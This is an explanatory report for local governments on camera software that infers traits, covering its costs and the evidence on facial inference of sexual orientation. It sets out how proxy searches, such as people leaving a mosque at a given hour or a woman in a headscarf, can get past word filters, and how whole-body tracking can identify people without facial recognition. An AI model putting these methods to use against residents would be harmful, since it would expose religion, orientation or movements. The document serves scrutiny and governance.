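# Automated detection of personal traits by cameras: how it works, where it has been used, and how to judge and govern it

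## What trait detection by camera is, and how to judge a system

Trait detection by camera uses software to assign a characteristic to a person from an image or video. The characteristic can be visible, such as a red jacket, or private, such as a political opinion. At some supermarket self-checkouts, software estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. A St Petersburg city official said that software on about 50,000 cameras there sorts passers-by into six racial and national types, and that law enforcement agencies act on the results (The Insider, *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras*, 2025).

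Much trait detection needs no new cameras, because the software runs on footage that a city already collects. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, expects video analytics to radically change what traditional surveillance cameras can do. A council may therefore first encounter trait detection as one item in a software contract.

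### Four tasks that go by one name

Software can do at least four different jobs with footage of a street, and people often call all of them facial recognition.

The simplest task is detecting that somebody is there. The software draws a box around each person or face, and it may do no more than count them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Facial recognition* (2019), a short guide to terms from a British research body, describes detection as the usual first step because it lets later steps process only the relevant part of the picture.

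Identification means working out who a person is. The software turns a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for faces already on file. In the live form that British police use, the file is a watchlist of wanted people. *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says that the system deletes the image immediately if a face matches nobody, and that an officer decides whether to approach if it may match somebody. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras of this kind in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026.

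Trait detection puts a single face or body in a category, without needing a list of names. *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the version that works on faces "facial characterization" and separates it from recognition because it classifies one face rather than comparing two. A watchlist search therefore yields nothing about most passers-by, whereas a system that detects gender or ethnicity labels everyone who walks past, including people the police have never heard of.

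CSIS complains that many warnings about facial recognition are really about characterisation. Campaigners also mix the two. ADC Memorial (2025), an anti-discrimination group that objected to the St Petersburg plan, described it as a special set-up of a facial recognition system. Buyers who confuse the two can waste money, because good test results for matching faces are no evidence that the same vendor's software can detect ethnicity or mood. Errors in characterisation are also harder to check. An officer can look at an identity card to see whether he has stopped the wrong person, but no such card shows whether someone labelled "conservative" is one.

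In description search, an operator types a phrase such as "man in a green coat with a suitcase", and the software ranks the people in the footage by how well they fit it. The Home Office gives the example of police searching hundreds of hours of high-street footage for one colour and style of jacket, to trace the route of somebody wanted for a violent offence. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval*, built a research version that aims to return everyone who matches a query, regardless of identity. Their test collection covers 65 attributes in ten groups, including gender, age, clothing, mobility aids and actions such as smoking or climbing a fence. They trained the model on 26 of these attributes and held back the other 39 to test whether it could find people by features it had never learned to label.

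A brochure's list of categories therefore does not show the limits of such a product, because users create their own categories when they type a query. A search can also produce suspects when nobody in the footage fits the query. The model that Park and colleagues describe returns a set number of best-ranked images, so a top twenty will include twenty people however poorly they match.

One product can do all four jobs in a row: it finds the people, searches for the jacket, labels the wearer and matches the face to a name. The distinctions still matter because a system may do one job well and another badly.

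### Kinds of trait, and how anyone could check them

A visible attribute is something an onlooker could describe, such as a hat, a headscarf, long hair, a wheelchair or apparent age. Two people looking at the same clear frame will usually agree on it, so an auditor can score the software against their answers.

Demographic categories such as gender, ethnicity and actual age are harder to determine because they depend partly on records or on how people describe themselves, and a camera captures only appearance. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026), a benchmark study of software that labels pedestrians, cautions against treating gender and apparent-age labels inferred from clothing, body shape or low-resolution images as verified facts about a person.

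An onlooker's judgment cannot be used to test software meant to detect hidden traits (sexual orientation, religious belief, political opinion). Someone has to ask the people in the pictures or find out in some other way, and the quality of the test depends on how they found out.

Emotions and intentions are passing states that may last less than a minute. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, software can sort faces by expression, such as smiles and frowns, but the claim that an expression reveals an emotion is highly contested. The Home Office uses the term "inferential technology" for tools that analyse the body and its movements to infer things such as emotions or actions. One of its examples is software that alerts a police station when somebody repeatedly paces a known suicide hotspot. Suicidal intent is a guess based on the visible pacing.

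A visible feature that stands in for another trait in this way is a proxy, and proxies make it hard to keep these kinds of trait separate. A headscarf is clothing, but it is also a fair guide to religion. The vocabulary of Park and colleagues includes wheelchairs, canes and crutches, so a search for these aids could find somebody who needs help, or it could produce a list of the disabled people who used a particular street. Legal definitions do not always cover proxies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's term "biometric categorisation" excludes sorting people by their clothes.

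### From image to action

A label has no effect on anyone until somebody uses it. That happens in the last of four steps: a camera captures an image, software draws an inference from it, the system flags the person as fitting a category or description, and somebody acts on the flag.

Footage of identifiable people can harm them by exposing where they go, regardless of what the software infers from it. Detection can also miss people. Park and colleagues chose a detector that looks for body poses because standard ones often overlook people who are lying down or have fallen. Missing them is a serious defect in a system that a city buys to find collapsed pedestrians.

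At the inference step, the software can misjudge people, and it can misjudge some groups more often than others. If the training images contain few older women, or few people in a certain kind of dress, the software may do worse on them, and an average over the whole test set will hide the difference.

Software of this kind typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. CSIS explains that in face matching, a lower cut-off misses fewer of the right people but catches more of the wrong ones. The same trade-off applies to trait detection. CSIS adds that people often treat similarity scores as more authoritative than they are. An officer who receives a flag on a phone may never see the score or know who chose the cut-off.

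The detection then leads to an action, such as sending an ambulance, showing an advertisement, making a police stop or adding an entry to a file. Greater accuracy does not prevent harm at this step. For example, software that detected political opinions without error would be more dangerous to a dissident than software that detected them badly.

### Discriminatory action

Discriminatory action takes two forms. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex or disability. A station guard who searches the bags of everyone the software labels "Central Asian" is doing this openly.

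Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule applies to everyone but burdens some groups more than others. "Stop anyone with a covered head" includes cyclists and people caught in the rain, but in practice it largely affects Muslim women and Sikh men. The rule is discriminatory unless whoever made it has an adequate justification. Unequal error rates can have a similar effect even where no rule mentions appearance. If the software wrongly flags members of one ethnic group twice as often as members of another, and officers stop everyone it flags, innocent members of the first group will face twice the risk of a pointless stop.

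Labelling people can help prevent unfair treatment. The Future of Privacy Forum cites an example from European Commission guidelines in which developers label biometric data by ethnic group so that a recruitment algorithm does not disadvantage some applicants. But those labels can later be used for other purposes, so an assessor has to find out who uses them.

### The numbers, with 100 people

A simple example can define the statistics that vendors and researchers use. Suppose 10 people in a crowd of 100 have some trait and 90 do not. The software flags 8 of the 10 and 9 of the 90.

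| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Do not have it | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- The base rate is the share of the people scanned who have the trait: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The true-positive rate, which engineers also call recall, is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
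- Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

Nine of the 17 flags here are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 10%. That rate is a share of the 90 people without the trait, so it doesn't mean that nine flags in ten are correct. Somebody deciding whether to trust a flag needs the precision, which is the share of the 17 flagged people who have the trait. Precision will be lower on a street where the trait is rarer, even if the software performs exactly as before.

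Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be badly misleading. The software in the example is right about 89 people, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 90. *Classification*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, describes a more extreme case in which only 1% of examples are positive, so a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless.

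Studies of hidden traits often report a different figure, the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains that the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. In the crowd of 100 there are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the person with the trait has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

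Now suppose the operator raises the cut-off, so that the software flags only 5 of the 10 and 2 of the 90. Precision rises to 5 in 7, about 71%, but the software misses half the people with the trait. The AUC is still 0.90, because the scores have not changed. A high AUC is evidence that the scores carry some information about the trait, but it is not enough on its own to work out how many of the people officers stop will have it.

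### An invented city and six questions

An invented city of one million residents has 5,000 street cameras. This is a modest network compared with St Petersburg's, which has more than 117,000 cameras, as Dmitriev reports in *Более 117 тысяч камер* (2026), "More than 117,000 cameras". A vendor offers the council a software upgrade that would scan 100,000 passers-by a day, or about 36 million a year. It would add trait labels for passers-by and description search across the footage. The council can accept the whole upgrade, part of it or none.

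Whoever advises the council has six questions to ask. Asking them in order saves work, because a bad answer early on can settle the matter. For example, if nobody can read a trait from an image, there is little point in debating which officers may see the label. In its response to the Home Office consultation, JUSTICE (2026), a British law-reform charity, proposed a similar test in statute that would require police tools to be shown to be scientifically valid, necessary and proportionate before any use.

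1. What does the system infer? "People analytics" might mean a headcount, coat colours or a guess at religion. For description search the answer depends on what operators can type.
2. Is the trait readable from an image? Much turns on what the vendor compared its labels with, whether that was an onlooker's opinion, an official record or the person's own account.
3. What is a flag worth? The figure that matters is precision among this city's passers-by, at the cut-off that its police would actually use.
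4. What action follows? The council needs to know who receives the flag and what they may do about it. Timing matters as well, since a live alert can send an officer across the street before anybody has checked it.
5. Is it lawful? The factors that the Home Office proposes to weigh give a first idea of what a legal assessment involves. They include the seriousness of the harm that police want to prevent, the number of people affected, and whether the technology locates people, identifies them or makes inferences about them.
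6. Which safeguards hold? A vendor may promise that operators will ignore the ethnicity labels. Software that never computes those labels gives the council much more to rely on.

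## Establishing what a system can infer and what it costs to run

The traits a camera system can infer depend on how its vendor built it. Some products sort people using a fixed list of labels, while others compare footage with phrases that a user types. A newer kind uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, to answer questions about the picture. One product may combine these designs. For example, a video package that the chip maker NVIDIA released to developers contains detectors, embedding models and vision-language models.

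### Fixed labels

A fixed-label classifier works on one person at a time. A detector draws a box around each person in the frame, and the software crops the image to each box. A neural network then turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for people who look alike. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a woman walks past, the network gives her the embedding (2, 1, 2), and the software has to decide whether the label "carrying a bag" applies. Before the product went on sale, people marked thousands of pictures as showing a bag or not, and a training program used those marks to find weights, here (0.5, −1, 1), and a constant, here −1. The software multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant, which gives a score s of 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1. A standard formula,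 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.73. The software flags a bag if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8. The learned boundary between "bag" and "no bag" is the set of points where s is zero.

Each label a system applies needs its own weights, which the system learns from pictures marked with that label. EFF, a US digital-rights group, obtained the manual for BriefCam, a video-analysis program popular with American police, and described the labels it offered around the time of the Covid pandemic. BriefCam sorted people into "man", "woman" and "child", and users could filter by hair colour, including pink, and by the colour and length of clothing. An officer with these labels cannot search for Sikhs or for people who look nervous, because the vendor never made labels for them.

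The list is a weaker limit if the system stores the embeddings. Anyone who has them, along with a few hundred pictures labeled for a new trait, can train another set of weights and apply it to footage the system has already processed. This requires no new cameras, although the new labels might be worthless.

### Typed descriptions

Verkada, an American camera company, used to offer a predefined list of this sort and then added a free-text search box. The company started from a publicly available model with billions of adjustable numbers. Training had made the model's embeddings of related images and texts more similar, and those of unrelated ones less similar. As a result, a photograph of a man in a green coat and the words "man in a green coat" have similar embeddings.

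The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products you get by multiplying the two lists number by number. The bottom line is the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a query has the embedding (2, 2, 1) and a picture has the embedding (2, 1, 2). The products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and each list has length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. A second picture, with the embedding (2, −1, 2), scores 4/9, or 0.44, so the software ranks it lower. These scores aren't probabilities, so 0.89 doesn't mean there is an 89% chance that the man's coat is green.

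The slow part of the work happens before anyone types a search. Verkada processes customers' video in advance so it doesn't have to run the footage through the large model for every search. In the benchmarks on NVIDIA's *RT-Embed Performance* page, the software samples 8 frames from every ten seconds of video and turns them into one list of 768 numbers. It converts a typed phrase into 768 numbers of the same kind in about 7 milliseconds.

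Such an index takes up little storage. At two bytes a number, a day of ten-second embeddings from all 5,000 cameras in the invented city would fill about 66 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The city could keep years of these embeddings, and an operator could then search old footage using a phrase that nobody had thought of when it was recorded.

NVIDIA's benchmark, however, covers whole scenes and shrinks each frame to 448 by 448 pixels. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall in a frame of 1,080 lines becomes about 40 pixels tall at best, too small to show much beyond the colour of a coat. A vendor who wants to search for people's attributes therefore also has to compute embeddings of the separate cut-outs, as the NVIDIA package does for what it calls object attributes. An assessor should find out whether a product stores an index of street scenes or of individual pedestrians, because the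 second is considerably more intrusive.

### Questions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model generates a text answer instead of a score. The software divides the picture into patches and converts them into tokens, the same kind of unit the model uses for fragments of words, so that the model can process the picture and the question as one sequence. The question can be about anything, such as whether somebody has fallen, what is written on a banner, or whether the man by the gate looks nervous. The model may well give a fluent answer to the last question even if the picture contains no evidence either way.

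NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* describes a live-video set-up in which the model receives 80 frames (7,840 tokens) from each ten seconds of footage and answers a short question with yes or no. One graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models, could handle up to 51 cameras this way. The answer arrived on average 3.6 seconds after each ten-second stretch ended. When the model had to write a caption of about 100 tokens instead, the GPU could handle up to 33 cameras.

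The wording of the question given to the model is part of the system. If the question is "Is anyone behaving suspiciously?", what counts as suspicious depends on the model. An administrator who edits the question changes what the system infers on every camera at once, and a council that approved the purchase might never find out.

These models can also combine clues that reveal little separately. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 invented people, each given ten images and a written profile containing addresses, travel details and other private facts. More than 50 models were set tasks such as deciding whether two pictures showed the same person, or working from a face to a location and from there to an identity. The paper reports that 60% of widely used models could link clues in this way, with accuracy of up to 80%. The material included documents and clear pictures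 and was much tidier than street footage, so the figures are a poor guide to what a street camera would yield. They do show that general-purpose models have this ability, including ones that anybody can download. When an operator runs a downloaded model, there is no outside provider to notice or refuse a query.

### Who chooses the trait

When a system uses fixed labels, the vendor chooses the traits and an assessor can ask for the list, but typed descriptions and free questions let the user choose them, perhaps years after the purchase. Verkada moderates searches with a filter that blocks results for some queries and relies partly on tools from OpenAI. The company concedes that results may still be inaccurate or offensive, and says it has tried not to make the filter overly restrictive.

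A word filter can block a search for "Muslim", but it is much harder to filter out proxies such as "woman in a headscarf", which is also a sensible way to describe a missing person. Verkada advertises that its search can read text, brands and logos, with shoplifting in mind, but the slogan on a campaign T-shirt is also text. A council cannot settle this by asking whether the product "detects political opinion", because the vendor can truthfully answer no.

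Place and time can also serve as proxies for a trait, without any description of the person. NVIDIA's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds* (2026) recommends combining the output of detectors with embeddings, so that one typed request can specify an object, a location and a time. The page's example concerns vehicles, but the same method would find everyone who left a particular building between one and two o'clock on a Friday. If the building is a mosque, the result is a list of probable worshippers, even though the software contains no religious label. The same search would work for a clinic, a union office or a party meeting.

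### Following someone without the face

A list of clips reveals more when software can join them into one person's route, which it can do without facial recognition. Within a single camera's view, a tracker compares each frame with the one before. If the box around a person has moved a plausible distance and its contents look much the same, the tracker treats it as the same person and keeps its number. NVIDIA advertises that its tracking software keeps these numbers when something briefly hides the person and when the person moves from one camera's view to another's.

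Where two cameras' views overlap, the software matches people mainly by position. An engineer calibrates both cameras against the same floor plan, so that the software can convert a position in either picture into a spot on the ground. If a box from each picture falls on the same spot at the same moment, both boxes show the same person. When the cameras are further apart, the software uses the time between sightings and an appearance embedding of the whole body, including clothing, build and luggage. If somebody leaves one camera's view at 14:03 and the next camera is 250 metres away, the walk will take about three minutes, so the software need only compare people who appear there between about 14:05 and 14:09.

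The method works poorly when many people dress alike, as in school uniforms or black winter coats, and it may treat someone who takes off a jacket as a new person. Errors also accumulate along a route. If each handover is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all the handovers on a ten-handover route will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

A correct track of someone's movements can identify them even if their face is not in any database. The track may run from their front door in the morning to their desk, and few people share both a home and a workplace. People tracked by a system that "does not use facial recognition" are therefore not necessarily anonymous. EFF warned that companies were already planning to get around bans on facial recognition with other kinds of video analytics, and whole-body tracking fits that description.

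### What the upgrade would cost the city

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day, and a network of 5,000 cameras produces about 13 billion. Analyzing every frame is unnecessary because a pedestrian hardly changes in a thirtieth of a second. Sampling one frame a second still leaves 86,400 images per camera per day, or 432 million across the network.

Companies that host AI models charge by the token. According to Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, an image takes about 1,120 tokens by default in the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, and 280 at the low setting. Suppose the vendor picks the low setting and adds a question of 70 tokens, and the model answers in 10. In August 2026 Google charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing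 (November 2026)* (2026), from a company that sells software for choosing between models, gives the same rates as of 25 October. One image then costs

(350 × $0.30 + 10 × $2.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.00013,

or 13 cents per thousand images. At one frame a second from every camera, the bill would be about $56,000 a day, or $20.5 million a year.

Most of that money would go on analysing footage of empty pavements and of people the model had already processed a second earlier. NVIDIA's *How to Run Vision Language Model Inference on Live Video Streams* (2026) advises developers to pick out the relevant stretches of video and send only those to the large model. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Performance* describes a product that works this way, in which a detector raises an alert and a vision-language model confirms it.

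If each of the city's 100,000 daily passers-by appears on ten cameras and the tracker keeps one clear picture from each camera, the system processes a million pictures a day, or 200 per camera. The bill then falls to $130 a day, or about $47,000 a year. Google halves the price for work that can wait, which suits an operator who is filling a database rather than sending out patrols. The default image setting would roughly triple the bill. Google also charges for hidden reasoning as output, so 200 tokens of it per picture would make the job nearly five times as expensive.

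Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper still. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *Google: Gemma 4 26B A4B*, a price page on a marketplace for hosted models, listed fifteen companies offering this vision model. They charged $0.04 to $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.15 to $0.60 per million output tokens. If the images take the same number of tokens as before, processing the city's million pictures a day would cost $5,700 to $21,000 a year.

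The filter is the expensive part. In NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance*, one GPU detects and tracks people and objects on up to 50 cameras at the full 30 frames a second, and the company recommends leaving 10 to 15% of capacity spare. With 15% spare, the city needs 118 GPUs. GPU rents vary, but at a placeholder rate of $2 an hour per GPU, which the council can replace with its own quotation, tracking costs about $2.1 million a year.

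| What the city runs | Daily load | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, one frame a second from every camera | 432 million images | $20.5 million |
| Hosted model, one picture per person per camera | 1 million images | $47,000 |
| The same, as work that can wait | 1 million images | $24,000 |
| Open-weight model at an outside host | 1 million images | $5,700 to $21,000 |
| Detection and tracking on all cameras | 118 GPUs | $2.1 million |
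| Searchable index of all scenes | 35 GPUs | $0.6 million |
| One yes/no question about all video | 116 GPUs | $2.0 million |

The last three rows use the $2 placeholder and leave out cameras, storage and staff. The index is cheap because NVIDIA's embedding software handled 170 cameras on one GPU. Answering a yes/no question about every ten seconds of video from every camera takes about as many GPUs as tracking. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the tracker processes every frame, while the vision-language model processes only eight frames a second at low resolution and gives one answer for the whole scene rather than one for each person. A city could also track more cheaply by analysing fewer frames. For one small device, NVIDIA suggests running the detector on every other frame, which halves the detector's load while the tracker fills the gaps.

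A council cannot rely on its budget to limit what the system does, because trait labels make up only about 2% of a bill that includes tracking. A city may well buy the tracking for a reason that few residents would object to, such as counting pedestrians or finding people who have collapsed. It can then label every passer-by for about $9.50 per camera per year. (St Petersburg's licences for ethnicity software cost more, about $54 a camera for the first 8,000.) A further trait would cost even less, since ten more tokens in the question and five in the answer would add about $15 a day for the whole city.

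### Compared with watching and following

People could do the same labelling, and governments have considered paying them for it. Joh's *A Gig Surveillance Economy* describes a proposal from about 2003 to pay freelance "spotters" $8 to $10 an hour to look at pictures from pipelines, dams and other sites on their home computers and report whether they saw a person or a vehicle. At five seconds a picture, the city's million daily pictures would take spotters about 1,390 hours. Even at the $10 an hour proposed around 2003, that would cost $13,900 a day, compared with $130 for the hosted model. Cost is also why people have always watched little video live. Scraba's *Now See This*, an NVIDIA announcement, cites an estimate that people watch less than 1% of video from industrial cameras live. NVIDIA sells the automated alternative, but the estimate is plausible.

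The best-known attempt to price surveillance concerns following people rather than watching screens. In 2012 the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* that police had carried out a search when they fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Several of the justices dwelt on how difficult such tracking used to be, but gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, supplied them. They divided an FBI agent's yearly pay and benefits by 2,600 working hours to get $50 an hour, and built up the other methods from there:

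| Method, over 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275.00 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250.00 |
| Radio beeper and a two-agent car | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $0.04 |

The estimates cover the cost of collecting locations, but not equipment or the time later spent analyzing the results. Covertly following someone by car for four weeks cost $184,800, while GPS tracking for the same period cost $240. Bankston and Soltani proposed as a rule of thumb for American courts that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They admitted that a factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary. They also anticipated the objection that the rule punishes the police for being efficient, and replied that the problem is a radical and sudden increase in police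 power without new legal limits.

Their method does not quite fit camera tracking, because the cost hardly depends on how many people the police want to follow. The city's 118 GPUs would cost $236 an hour at the placeholder rent. That is slightly less than the 2014 price of five agents following one person on foot, and it would cover everybody who walks past the city's cameras. If 100,000 people pass them each day, tracking would cost about six cents per person per day, compared with $6,000 for the five agents. The two services are not equal, because the agents would keep their target in sight all day and the cameras would catch only parts of a route. But the agents cost about 100,000 times as much per person, so the cameras would still be cheaper after large allowances for that difference and for a wrong guess about GPU rents.

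### What to ask the vendor to disclose

The council can't tell from marketing terms such as "smart search" what a system can infer or what it costs to run, so it should put its questions in writing and make the answers part of the contract.

- Which models does the product use, in which versions? Vendors can be vague about this even in technical documents: NVIDIA's benchmark page for vision-language models names one model in its table of settings and a different one in its closing note.
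- Can a model change without the council's consent? Morph reports that Google now sends requests for one retired Gemini model to its successor automatically, so a test of the old model may say little about the one that is running.
- What is the complete list of labels, including any that the software computes but does not display?
- Does the system store embeddings of people, of scenes or of both, and for how long? Deleting the video while keeping the embeddings leaves much of the search capability in place.
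- What can users type, and which queries does the filter block? The assessor should sit down at the product and try "Muslim", "woman in a headscarf" and "person with a placard", on their own and with a street and an hour added.
- What are the exact questions that the software puts to a vision-language model, who can edit them, and does the system log the edits?
- Who sets the thresholds, and what image size and frame rate did the vendor use in its tests? Results from sharp close-ups will not carry over to a pedestrian 40 pixels tall.
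- Does the tracker join sightings across cameras, and can the city switch that off while keeping the headcount?
- Where do the pictures go? OpenRouter by default passes each request to one of several hosts, although customers can exclude some of them, and Google uses material from its free tier to improve its products but not material from paying customers.
- What would one more trait cost, in money and in working days? If the answer is nothing and an afternoon, the council should assess the system for the traits it could infer as well as those in the brochure.

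## Testing claims about hidden traits: sexual orientation, politics and criminality

Training software to apply a new label is easy, but the label may be meaningless. The best-known evidence on hidden traits comes from a few studies of face photographs published between 2016 and 2024. Most used pictures that people had chosen and posted themselves, which look very different from street-camera images.

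### Sexual orientation and the 91% figure

For *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University collected 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating site. They inferred users' orientation from their stated gender and the gender they were looking for. All the users were white and between 18 and 40, and about half were gay.

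Wang and Kosinski used an ordinary method. They ran each cropped face through VGG-Face, a free program for recognising people, which turned it into 4,096 numbers. They then condensed these to 500 and fitted weights to them, much as in the earlier example of the label "carrying a bag". They did not train the VGG-Face network itself to detect orientation.

With one photograph of each person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges shown the same kind of pictures scored 0.61 and 0.54.

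The widely quoted "91% accuracy" is the AUC for men with five photographs each. It means that when the software compares one gay man with one straight man, it rates the gay man as more likely to be gay in 91 of 100 pairs. This measure assumes that exactly one man in each pair is gay, which an operator scanning passers-by would have no way of knowing.

The share of people labelled correctly depends on the cut-off. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.91 then allows a cut-off that labels about 83% of the gay men and 83% of the straight men correctly. With one photograph each, the figure is about 73%. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, a reply to their critics that they last updated in 2022, explain the comparison of pairs properly. Yet when they answer the objection that calling every man straight would be right about 93% of the time, they set that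 figure beside their own 91% as if the two measured the same thing. (In their own example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 53 of the 100 highest-scoring men are straight.)

### Glasses, beards and camera angles

Wang and Kosinski also published average faces for each group. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell wrote that many of the differences between these faces looked superficial. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian did not, and glasses appeared only on the gay faces. The three critics, two Google researchers and a Princeton psychologist, asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits.

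The answers matched the pictures. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache than those attracted to men, and 39% more likely to work outdoors, which would tan their faces. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them.

The critics then used only the questionnaire answers to guess which woman in a pair was lesbian and which was straight. Guessing that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither wore it, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, compared with 71% for Wang and Kosinski's software using one photograph of each woman. Guessing by height, a physical trait that differs between the groups, was right only 51% of the time.

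This is a good argument about women, but the essay gives no matching figure for men, on whom the software had done better. Its claim about camera angles is more of a conjecture. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors suggest that straight men tend to hold the phone low, which makes the jaw look larger and the forehead smaller, while straight women tend to hold it high. The average faces fit this, and the critics took selfies to show the effect, but they did not measure the angles in the dating photographs.

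Psychologists were already having a similar dispute about human judges. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people picked out gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but with only 52% from pictures their friends had posted. These critics add that judges do no better than chance when researchers control pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences*, a reply to one sceptical study, counters that roughly 22 articles since 2007 have reported better-than-chance guesses from faces or parts of faces. Many of these photographs therefore probably contain cues that people can use, and the dispute is about what those cues are.

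### Two replications and a blurred face

In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis from the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) repeated the experiment with 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. With one picture per person, the AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, so this time the software did better on women.

Leuner then shrank each face to a grid of five by five coloured squares, which removes the nose and the jawline. The AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, so much of the signal was available from patches of colour and brightness. A separate classifier that used only the positions of 83 points on the face did about as well (0.62 and 0.72).

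The thesis also weakens the critics' case. Leuner balanced the men's photographs so that beards were equally common in both groups, and the AUC changed little, to 0.67. Balancing glasses had the same result. Head angle correlated only weakly with orientation. When Leuner ran the critics' selfies through the software, with and without the glasses, make-up and changes of angle, every label stayed the same, but this test involved only three people. Beards or glasses alone therefore can't explain the men's result, but a mixture of many small cues still could.

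The source of the photographs is a worse problem. About 90% of the gay men's photographs that Leuner retrieved, and 93% of the gay women's, came from two sites that cater only to gay users. All the straight people's photographs came from a third site. If the sites compress images differently, or attract people with different phones, software can score well by identifying the website. Leuner mentions compression as a possible explanation. The blurred-face result is especially vulnerable, since no amount of blurring would remove a difference in brightness between websites.

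*Where Do We Come From?*, a 2022 dissertation by Dawei Wang (a different Wang), avoids that problem because its roughly 15,000 gay and straight users all came from the same American dating site. With results averaged over each person's photographs, the AUC was 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women.

Wang then covered the middle of each picture with a larger and larger rectangle. The software still did better than chance when the rectangle covered half the picture, which hid essentially the whole face, and even when only a thin border remained, about 3% of the picture. Each photograph's average colour alone also predicted orientation better than chance. Gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's, and the backgrounds were brighter by about as much as the faces. Wang and Kosinski had speculated that testosterone gives straight men darker skin, but that would not explain the difference in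 the backgrounds.

| AUC for sexual orientation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges in the same study | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner, one photograph | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, one photograph as 25 squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang, average over each person's photographs | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang, only expression, head angle, glasses and open eyes | 0.55 | 0.61 |

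An anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski shared has also raised doubts about the original figures. The statistician Andrew Gelman relayed it in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. The reanalysts shuffled the records and repeated the published steps for selecting people, but never got the numbers of gay men and lesbians reported in the paper. After one reshuffle, every AUC was below 0.57.

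That would be serious if true, but Gelman had not checked it. The shared files also differ from the originals, because the researchers had removed some variables and added random noise to protect anonymity. Mismatching faces and labels by mistake during the shuffling would also push the AUC towards 0.5. Two people found a signal using their own photographs, so the evidence that one exists doesn't depend on these files. But the figure of 0.81 for men does depend on them, and neither replication came near it with a single photograph.

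### Kosinski's answer, and the charge of physiognomy

Kosinski and Wang list both replications as successes and give several reasons for thinking that the software responds to the face itself. VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person across different photographs, so it should ignore things that change between them. Heat maps showed that it relied mainly on the facial area. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC above 0.70 for men and above 0.60 for women.

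The first reason looks weak. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors cite a researcher who used VGG-Face's numbers to tell happy faces from neutral ones with 92% success, and to pick out heads turned to the right with no errors in 576 images. Dawei Wang's results with covered faces also count against it. The outline of the face is better evidence, but in Leuner's photographs it was one of the least informative parts of the face. The outline in a photograph also depends on how somebody holds the camera.

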